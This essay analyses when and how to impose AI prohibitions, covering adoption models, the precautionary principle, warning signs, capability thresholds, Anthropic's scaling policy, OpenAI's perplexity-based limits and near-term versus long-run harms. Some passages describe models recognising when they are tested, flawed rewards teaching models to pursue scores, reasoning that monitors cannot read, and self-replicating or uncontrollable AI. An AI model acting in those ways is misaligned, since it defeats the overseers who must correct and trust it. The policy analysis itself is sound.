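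With these figures, the best course is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay loses only a small part of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future. This result applies only where a disaster would cost more than the technology produces. Where the possible damage is small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

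Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. A tax that varied by sector could correct this. If that is impractical, governments can still do better than leaving companies alone by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until people are confident it is safe. This supports temporary bans on certain uses much more than it supports a permanent red line.

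Acemoglu and Lensman stress that all the figures are highly uncertain, and the 40 and 60 years are not predictions. They chose the 20% by doubling an expert estimate of existential risk. In their economic model, a disaster does damage only in sectors that have adopted the technology. This leaves out dangers that begin inside a developer before any customer uses the AI model, like the break-ins of 2026.

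The Acemoglu and Lensman model assumes that people learn about the danger simply by letting time pass, which Gans calls "lab learning". Gans objects that people may discover some harms only by using AI widely. A delay would then postpone that knowledge as well as the benefits.

An invented example shows how being able to learn and reverse course can change the decision. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does harm of 3 in each. Adopting it has an expected value of 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, per period, so a government that could learn nothing should refuse. Now suppose that using AI for one period reveals whether it is harmful, and the government can then withdraw it. The first period still loses 0.2 on average, but there is a 60% chance that AI proves harmless and brings 1 in the second, which adds 0.6. The expected total is +0.4, so adopting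 it is worth the risk. If the government could not withdraw it, the expected total would be −0.4.

Gans compares the best rate of early adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn anything:

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists make no change |

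An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more. A pessimist would not, but might accept a small amount of adoption to learn more.

Both kinds of learning happen with AI. The trial with novices measured biological uplift without releasing anything dangerous, and the UK AI Security Institute measures hacking on simulated networks. It is much harder to learn in a laboratory how AI companions affect lonely teenagers or how propaganda changes an election. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for harms that build up through ordinary use and that governments can reverse. These are mainly the harms Gans has in mind, including lost jobs and misinformation. The argument is little help with catastrophes, because a catastrophe might be the first clear evidence of the risk.

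The two models agree more than they first appear to. In both, irreversible harm makes an otherwise willing government more cautious. Neither supports delaying a ban on a use that has almost no benefit, such as giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

### Precaution

Some people would settle the matter with the precautionary principle, which in its strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk. It requires regulators to act even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. An example is the demand that developers prove before deployment that a system will stay inside a red line.

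The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice creates risks, including the choice to do nothing. If governments ban models with expert knowledge of virology, they make an engineered pandemic less likely, but they may also slow the search for a vaccine against a natural one, so the principle would forbid both the models and the ban.

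In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can be sensible, much like buying insurance. He objects to counting the risks on only one side of a decision.

Bengio defends precaution for AI in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Nobody knows when AI will match human experts at almost every mental task, and laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including Bengio, thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away. He argues that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle under such uncertainty, and that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. Precaution could delay AI's benefits, but he argues that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer "a bit later" to avoid a risk that everyone dies.

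Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called such reasoning about AI "silly", since an infinite loss can justify almost anything. For example, the possibility of a god who punishes Christian acts would justify the opposite wager. Bengio replies that the loss need not be infinite and that the probabilities are not tiny, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. The 5% figure is weak because answers to such questions vary greatly with the wording, but even a 0.5% chance would be far above the odds in Pascal's wager.

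Bengio's version also partly answers Sunstein, because Bengio wants decision-makers to weigh the benefits against the risks. When they do, acting early is not always better. Suppose the capability has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people when it arrives, an average loss of 400 million lives. If a rule averts 10% of that loss, then under Priya's probabilities, starting it two years earlier saves 6 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die worldwide each year. If the rule held back medical progress that would have prevented one in twenty of those deaths, 3 million more people would die in each of the two extra years, cancelling the gain.

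A halt to all AI research could conceivably do close to that much harm, but a ban on unauthorised self-replication would do far less, since hospitals don't need models that copy themselves onto other people's computers. Precaution is therefore much easier to defend for narrow red lines than for broad ones, even when the danger is the same.

### Waiting for warning signs

In the same article Etzioni proposed watching for warning signs instead, which he called canaries, after the birds that miners once used to detect poisonous gas. A blog post, *Response to Oren Etzioni*, reprints the article with objections. There were four canaries:

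- AI that works out for itself what it needs to learn and how
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- AI doctors that can do most of a human doctor's job
- AI that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni argued that when a canary "collapses", people will have "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and identify red lines.

The conversation canary has clearly collapsed. When Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that a trophy didn't fit into a carry-on bag because it was too large, Alexa couldn't say what to do. By the end of 2022, the public could discuss complex topics with language models. The other canaries are harder to judge. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but not on every road or in all weather. AI can do parts of a doctor's job. People at OpenAI still set the company's research priorities.

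Four years after ChatGPT's release, Etzioni looks half right about the time available. There has been enough time to identify red lines, since the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 named several, but not enough for governments to agree on them.

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to put a prohibition in place before the capability arrives. If the warning comes two years before the capability and the prohibition takes three years, the prohibition is a year late. That is true whether the capability arrives in 2028 or 2058, so even someone who expects it to be decades away should not rely on so short a warning. A global treaty with inspections would probably need at least eight years' warning.

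The dangerous capability may also come before the expected signs. Etzioni's signs of human-level AI included driving a car and treating a patient, but an AI system can be dangerous without doing either. OpenAI's models took over the British institute's hardest test network before at least some of his signs had appeared.

People may also disagree about whether they have seen a warning. A high score on the virology test, for example, could mean that the danger had grown or that the test was easy. Each sign that people explain away makes the next easier to explain away. Choosing the signs beforehand would partly address this, and *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for identifying them.

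The response to Etzioni compares waiting for canaries to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic has begun. The comparison is fair about the need to prepare early, because nobody can train epidemiologists or build laboratories in the weeks after an outbreak. But it fits AI less well in another respect, because health officials know roughly what to prepare for from studying many past epidemics, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

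That difference is a reason to start with work that will be useful whatever form the danger takes, such as training inspectors, agreeing on how to test models and settling who may enter a data centre. This work is slow, and governments can safely postpone only what they could finish after a warning and before the harm occurs.

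## A calendar date or a capability threshold

Governments that disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive may still be able to agree on what should happen when it does. They could sign a prohibition that is triggered by a test result instead of a date. AI companies have tried this approach since 2023, so there is some evidence of how it works in practice.

### Five ways to time a prohibition

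A prohibition can take effect as soon as governments adopt it, on a later date set in its text, or only when a test shows that AI has reached a capability threshold. Governments can also set it to expire after some years unless they renew it, or start with light requirements and tighten them in steps.

Suppose governments today finish the text of a ban on AI systems that can copy themselves onto other people's computers and survive there, and compare five versions of it. The last version requires only reporting at first and adds stricter limits as test scores rise.

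| Version | Capability arrives in one year | In seven years | Not within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force at once | In time | In time, after seven years of restrictions that were not yet needed | Thirty years of needless restrictions |
| In force after three years | Two years late | In time, four years early | Twenty-seven years of needless restrictions |
| Triggered by a test | In time only if the test and the inspectors are ready | In time, if the test still works | Never takes effect, and costs only the testing |
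| In force at once, expiring after five years | In time | Lapses two years too soon unless renewed | Lapses after five years of needless restrictions |
| Tightening in steps | Late if AI jumps past several steps at once | In time, if the tests still work | Only the reporting duty applies |

The fixed-date version depends most on a forecast, because it works well only if the date falls shortly before the capability arrives. The test-triggered version can work in all three cases, but only if the test is ready in time and still detects the capability in later models. If the capability is a year away, developing a test and training inspectors may take longer than that. If it is seven years away, a test written for today's models may miss the capability in a 2033 model that does the same thing in a different way.

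An expiry date makes sense for a rule that may prove unnecessary. But if a decade passes without harm, it is hard to tell whether the danger was never there or the ban was working, so governments may let a useful rule lapse. The US Congress, for example, let its 1994 ban on assault weapons expire in 2004.

These differences matter only when a ban is costly, so they give no reason to delay keeping AI away from nuclear launch authority.

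### From if-then commitments to Seoul

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the general case for conditional rules in a 2024 paper on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer would have to make sure customers could not easily get that help. Someone who thinks such a model is decades away can accept this commitment, because it requires little until the model exists.

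Anthropic had already built its safety policy on this principle in September 2023. In May 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other experts proposed a version for governments in the journal *Science*. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* summarises their plan, in which policies take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Requirements tighten if AI advances rapidly and relax if progress slows. The experts also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it in response to worrying abilities.

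At a summit in Seoul the next day, sixteen companies made a weaker promise. They agreed to publish thresholds at which their models' risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies besides Anthropic that have since adopted such frameworks.

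### What became of Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divided safeguards into levels and required the company to have the next level in place if a model passed a capability threshold. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires" the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

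This worked for the lower levels. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU later began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

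On 24 February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. It is hard to persuade other companies or governments to act on a threshold when no one can be certain that a model has crossed it.

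Anthropic also blamed slower government action than it had hoped for and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

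Williams and Freund also describe an incentive problem, which Anthropic acknowledged. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The same problem affects any rule under which a company tests its own models and bears the cost if one crosses the threshold.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They add that if competition really is the obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

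Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy on balance. The old promise was already conditional by its second version, in which a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. They think honesty about the limits is better than a pledge the company wouldn't keep. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic, but it also implies that a company's own threshold is a poor substitute for a red line. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the delay was voluntary and Anthropic decided how long it would last.

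The new policy doesn't solve the measurement problem. The February version sets the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. METR used a different baseline for its November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, but its range was too wide to show whether progress had doubled.

The February version also omitted cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment, and Anthropic gave no reason. Within months, AI agents were breaking into real companies' systems. Thresholds for particular capabilities protect people only against dangers that someone has thought to include.

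### Pachocki's common limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more general measure on 22 November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a huge body of text, and that developers should therefore compare how well their models predict text.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that has read "I really like" and must predict "chocolate". Testers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results over the whole text:

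log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a model gave the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities would be 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61. The model's score is their average, 0.84, and better predictions would lower it.

OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on code kept out of their training data. The table converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token (the geometric mean, or e raised to minus the score). The last column gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks and, unlike log-perplexity, measures finished models. The figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

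| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | – |

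According to Pachocki, a model scoring about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores between roughly 0.68 and 0.70, where a model would typically give the correct token about a 50% chance. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. The unreleased model scores 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra, and another drop of that size would bring OpenAI to 0.703, just above that range.

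He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects current alignment checks to become less reliable as perplexity scores fall, and he expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them.

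Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help bring fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring improves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed his proposal to tie industry-wide limits to a measure of model intelligence. But Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 on that measure, but hasn't proposed a limit there.

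The measure has advantages for a rule about unknown dangers. It sums up broad ability in one number and, unlike a benchmark, doesn't soon reach a maximum. Developers can also measure it before the later training stage of reinforcement learning. However, they can't tell from a score which abilities will come with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

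### Comparing scores between companies

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with negative log-probabilities that add up to 900. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,250, the first model scores 0.90 and the second scores 0.72, which makes the second look far more advanced.

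On the day the essay came out, David Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach an unadjusted limit sooner. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

Each company has also used its own test text. The loss figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for the company's best internal model. On OpenAI's scale, even Claude 1 would be far beyond the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

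Both problems look solvable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 models with downloadable weights on the same texts and corrected for differences in how they split text into tokens. The main result changed little whether the texts were code, web pages or other material. An outside tester could do the same with unreleased models, but companies would have to provide access, and the tester would have to keep the texts secret so nobody could train on them.

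### Ability gained after pretraining

The more serious objection is that the measure doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all of the improvement between them came from later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that this makes loss inadequate as the basis for a limit, though he considers it an excellent research tool. A limit of 0.89, for instance, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the capability index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

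Ivanov estimated how much a limit on log-perplexity would slow progress. Among the 19 downloadable models, the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed log-perplexity, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. At that pace, a capability one year away would arrive in about two years, and one seven years away in about thirteen. The extra time could be very useful for building monitors or finishing a treaty, but the limit would not stop a prohibited capability from arriving.

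Developers could also make their scores worse without making their products much worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan mentions subtler methods, such as changing how training winds down. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by raising it, whereas lowering a model's score on a broad capability index would usually mean selling a worse product or lying. Manheim thinks log-perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate manipulation would be easy.

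Kaplan's last objection is that a limit might increase the danger. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, and flaws in the rewards could teach those models to pursue high scores instead of what people want. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests. OpenAI worries instead that better pretraining lets models solve problems without writing down reasoning that monitors can read. Both risks are plausible, and results from four models made by one company aren't enough to tell which is worse.

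Lawmakers have already had trouble with a simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. A legal threshold based on an indirect measure of ability like this one can stop working without anyone breaking the law. California and New York define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws depend on the assumption that more pretraining is the path to more advanced AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less computation than the threshold, and 机器之心 adds that some of these models advanced the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

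### Who verifies a limit on self-improvement

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of that work people still supervise. Evaluators inside the companies, with access much like an employee's, would test the strongest unreleased models. Companies would also wait some days before using a new model for their own capabilities research.

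Pachocki and Kaplan describe limits that companies would adopt and embedded evaluators could check. In September, the Global Call's organisers asked for an independently verified threshold on recursive self-improvement, which they want governments to impose and enforce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved some way towards their position and includes a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement among his principles for legislation, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

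Outside verification would deal with the incentive that undermined Anthropic's thresholds, because the people declaring that a model had crossed the line would no longer bear the consequences. It would not make measurement any easier. Pachocki's measure is precise but only loosely related to self-improvement. The organisers want to limit the acceleration of research, which is much harder to measure. Neither the organisers nor the companies have proposed a number.

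Another option is to limit the resources for research instead of its results. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log how they use their computing power and that auditors check the share spent on making AI more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, favours this approach because under a limit on finished models, companies would keep discovering better training methods, and progress could jump when the limit ended. But a limit on computing power also needs a starting date or a trigger, and auditors would have to decide which research counts as making AI more capable.

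A conditional rule can also tighten gradually. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies devote a quarter of their computing power to safety once models reach 205 on the public version of the index, with the share rising after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. At the index's longer-run trend of 16.6 points a year, a model would reach 205 about two years and two months after GPT-6 Astra. If progress sped up, the requirement would apply sooner without anyone amending the rule.

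### What governments must still settle in advance

With a working threshold, governments don't have to predict when a capability will arrive in order to decide when a ban takes effect. They do need to know how fast AI is improving, because testing a model and enforcing a rule take time, and the trigger has to come early enough to allow for that:

trigger level = dangerous level − (yearly progress × years needed to respond) − measurement error

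Suppose that models become dangerous at 200 on a capability index, regulators need six months to respond, and scores may be wrong by 3 points. If scores rise by 16.6 points a year, regulators should start to respond at 200 − 8.3 − 3, or about 189. But on Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best internal models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, a rate of about 42 points a year. At that rate, the trigger should be 176. Three models from one company may exaggerate the trend, but the example shows that a well-chosen threshold could come too late if progress speeds up. Governments that use a capability threshold therefore still have to forecast progress, but over six months instead of thirty years, which is easier but not trivial.

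The kind of limit Pachocki proposes also needs a test for when development can resume. He suggests better monitoring, but nobody has defined how good it must be. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to continue. Unless companies and governments agree on the test beforehand, they will argue about it when a developer has a finished model and loses money every week its release is delayed.

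A treaty takes just as long to negotiate whether its prohibition begins on a set date or at a capability threshold, so governments still need a timeline to decide how urgently to start. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms for pacing now, policymakers will adopt flawed ones later. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any standard to need revisiting within a year or two, so the treaty should also specify who may change the threshold and how.

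For prohibitions that would hold back useful research, such as a limit on self-improvement, governments could set a calendar date by which the tests, inspectors and penalties must be ready, and use a capability threshold to decide when the prohibition begins. If the capability turned out to be thirty years away, they would have paid for inspectors they didn't yet need, but the research could have continued in the meantime.

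## Weighing near-term harm against longer-run risk

A capability threshold can determine when a prohibition begins, but governments also have to choose which prohibitions to work on first. Diplomats who spend 2027 negotiating limits on AI self-improvement will have less time to work on deepfakes and surveillance. Critics of the extinction warnings say they distract from near-term harm, which is happening now or likely within about three years. Others reply that longer-run risks are so much larger that they should come first.

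### Four questions inside "near-term"

Calling a harm near-term can mean that it occurs soon, that work on it has to start soon, that it is fairly certain, or that it is a familiar and limited kind of harm. These often go together, but a harm can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made a similar complaint about the division of the field into near-term and long-term work. They separate how advanced the AI is from how distant, how certain and how extreme its impacts are. All four are matters of degree, and a case can be high on one and low on another. For example, today's AI could have very long-lasting effects if biased algorithms entrench inequality.

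One of Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples depends on when work must start, though that date is not on their list. In 2016 Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose warnings Etzioni was criticising, had never relied on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether it was important and feasible to work on the problem yet.

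Suppose that AI able to survive on the internet despite opposition is twelve years away, and that only a global treaty with inspections could prevent it. Such treaties have taken eight to seventeen years, so negotiators may already be late. Ranking risks by when work must start, rather than by when the harm would occur, would move this one from near the bottom of a government's list to the top.

Experts' concerns don't divide neatly into near-term and longer-run risks either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk most concerned them for 2025–2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the top choice got only about twice that share.

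### The case for putting present harms first

The usual argument for putting present harms first has three premises. Attention and money are limited, so whatever goes to longer-run risk is taken from work on present harms. Present harms are certain, while longer-run risks are speculative. The two need different remedies, so work on one does little for the other. If all three premises are true, governments should spend most of their effort on the harms they can already see.

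Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes a moderate version of this argument. It accepts that developers must eventually work out how to keep very capable AI under control, and it supports continued research on misalignment in today's models. But it argues that policymakers and researchers should devote "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks, because resources are shrinking and there is "plenty of time" for the rest.

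That last claim is a fourth premise, and it has become hard to defend. In July 2025, Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Someone can still put present harms first, but no longer on the grounds that AI agents are far from being able to do AI research.

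Priorities should depend on how likely a measure is to reduce a harm, not on how certain the harm is. Criminals certainly use cloned voices to defraud people, but it is much less certain that an international ban would stop them, since fraud is already illegal almost everywhere. A ban on AI launch authority addresses a very uncertain danger, but two or three governments could put it into effect by themselves.

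The opposing case is that longer-run harms could be larger and irreversible. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Societies can replace a biased algorithm and compensate some of its victims, but they could not reverse an extinction.

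Near-term harms can also be irreversible. Autonomous drones can kill people, and a child whose face appears in sexual deepfakes can't get every copy deleted. The longer-run risks differ because everyone might suffer the irreversible loss at once, with nobody left to learn from it.

### Whether extinction warnings distract people

The first premise is a causal claim. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of it with three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's dangers.

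The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no clear change in the third. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

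One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a slightly weaker claim than the one in their title.

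The ratings also don't capture the scarcity that the premise is about. Participants could rate every danger ten out of ten, but a parliament has limited time to spend on bills. Participants answered straight after reading a few headlines, and years of coverage might affect them differently. They were also members of the public, not ministers or foundation directors.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* nevertheless treats the experiments as having settled the question, and calls the distraction claim "simply" untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads them more carefully. It accepts them as evidence against distraction in individual people, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and political agendas.

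### Money and legislative time

The evidence on institutions consists mostly of single cases. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They think such speculation hinders efforts to regulate AI's actual harms. One of their examples is SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risk that critics say steered American debate towards speculative threats. But the governor vetoed that bill, and in the same year signed laws against election deepfakes and AI-generated sexual images. The review covers arguments in academic papers, so it can't show how legislators would otherwise have spent their time.

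Efforts to address near-term harms and longer-run risks can compete for time, but they can also face the same opponents. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

Funding for groups that work on present harms didn't collapse either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work of this kind. These groups might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and grants take months to arrange, so the figures rule out only a quick, severe loss of funding.

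International meetings are better evidence for the critics, because their agendas are short. Three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit were about extreme dangers. The Global Call's organisers made a similar choice in September 2026, when they asked governments to put a threshold for self-improvement ahead of the other red lines. This shows that campaigners sometimes have to rank their aims, though it doesn't prove that the choice was wrong.

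Some critics go further and say that warnings of extinction serve AI companies by attracting investment and delaying regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds that the warnings and the investment did rise together, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. It adds that more investment wouldn't necessarily divert attention from present harms, because companies also worry about those harms damaging their brands. The paper accepts that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation, but argues that they can do this without mentioning extinction.

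The total budget isn't fixed either. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* asks companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If that money came from research to make AI more capable, work on present harms would lose no funding. Ministers' time is harder to expand, so the first premise is more convincing about diplomacy than about research.

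### Which red lines serve both aims

The third premise can be checked against the Global Call's own examples.

| Proposed line | Near-term harm it could reduce | Longer-run risk it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| AI that poses as human | Fraud and impersonation | Mass manipulation by AI systems |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Lost privacy, unfair treatment | Rulers whom nobody can remove |
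| Uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents | Break-ins and extortion | Failure of infrastructure, AI that seizes computers to run on |
| Autonomous weapons | Unlawful killing in present wars | Rapid escalation, armies with no soldiers to refuse orders |
| AI that people can't shut down at once | Damage by runaway agents | Loss of control |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Little so far | Engineered pandemics |
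| Self-replication and self-improvement | Little so far | Loss of control |
| AI authority over nuclear launch | None so far | Accidental nuclear war |

The premise is wrong about the first five, which serve both aims to some degree, but right about the last three. Inspecting a data centre to count its chips doesn't help victims of fraud, and labelling synthetic video doesn't slow down automated research.

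None of these lines serves only the near-term aim. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried most about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, but the table contains no line on bias or jobs because these harms vary in degree, which an absolute prohibition handles poorly. A hiring tool, for example, can be slightly or very unfair. Bias and job losses need ordinary regulation, so a government that worked only on red lines would neglect them even if every red line succeeded.

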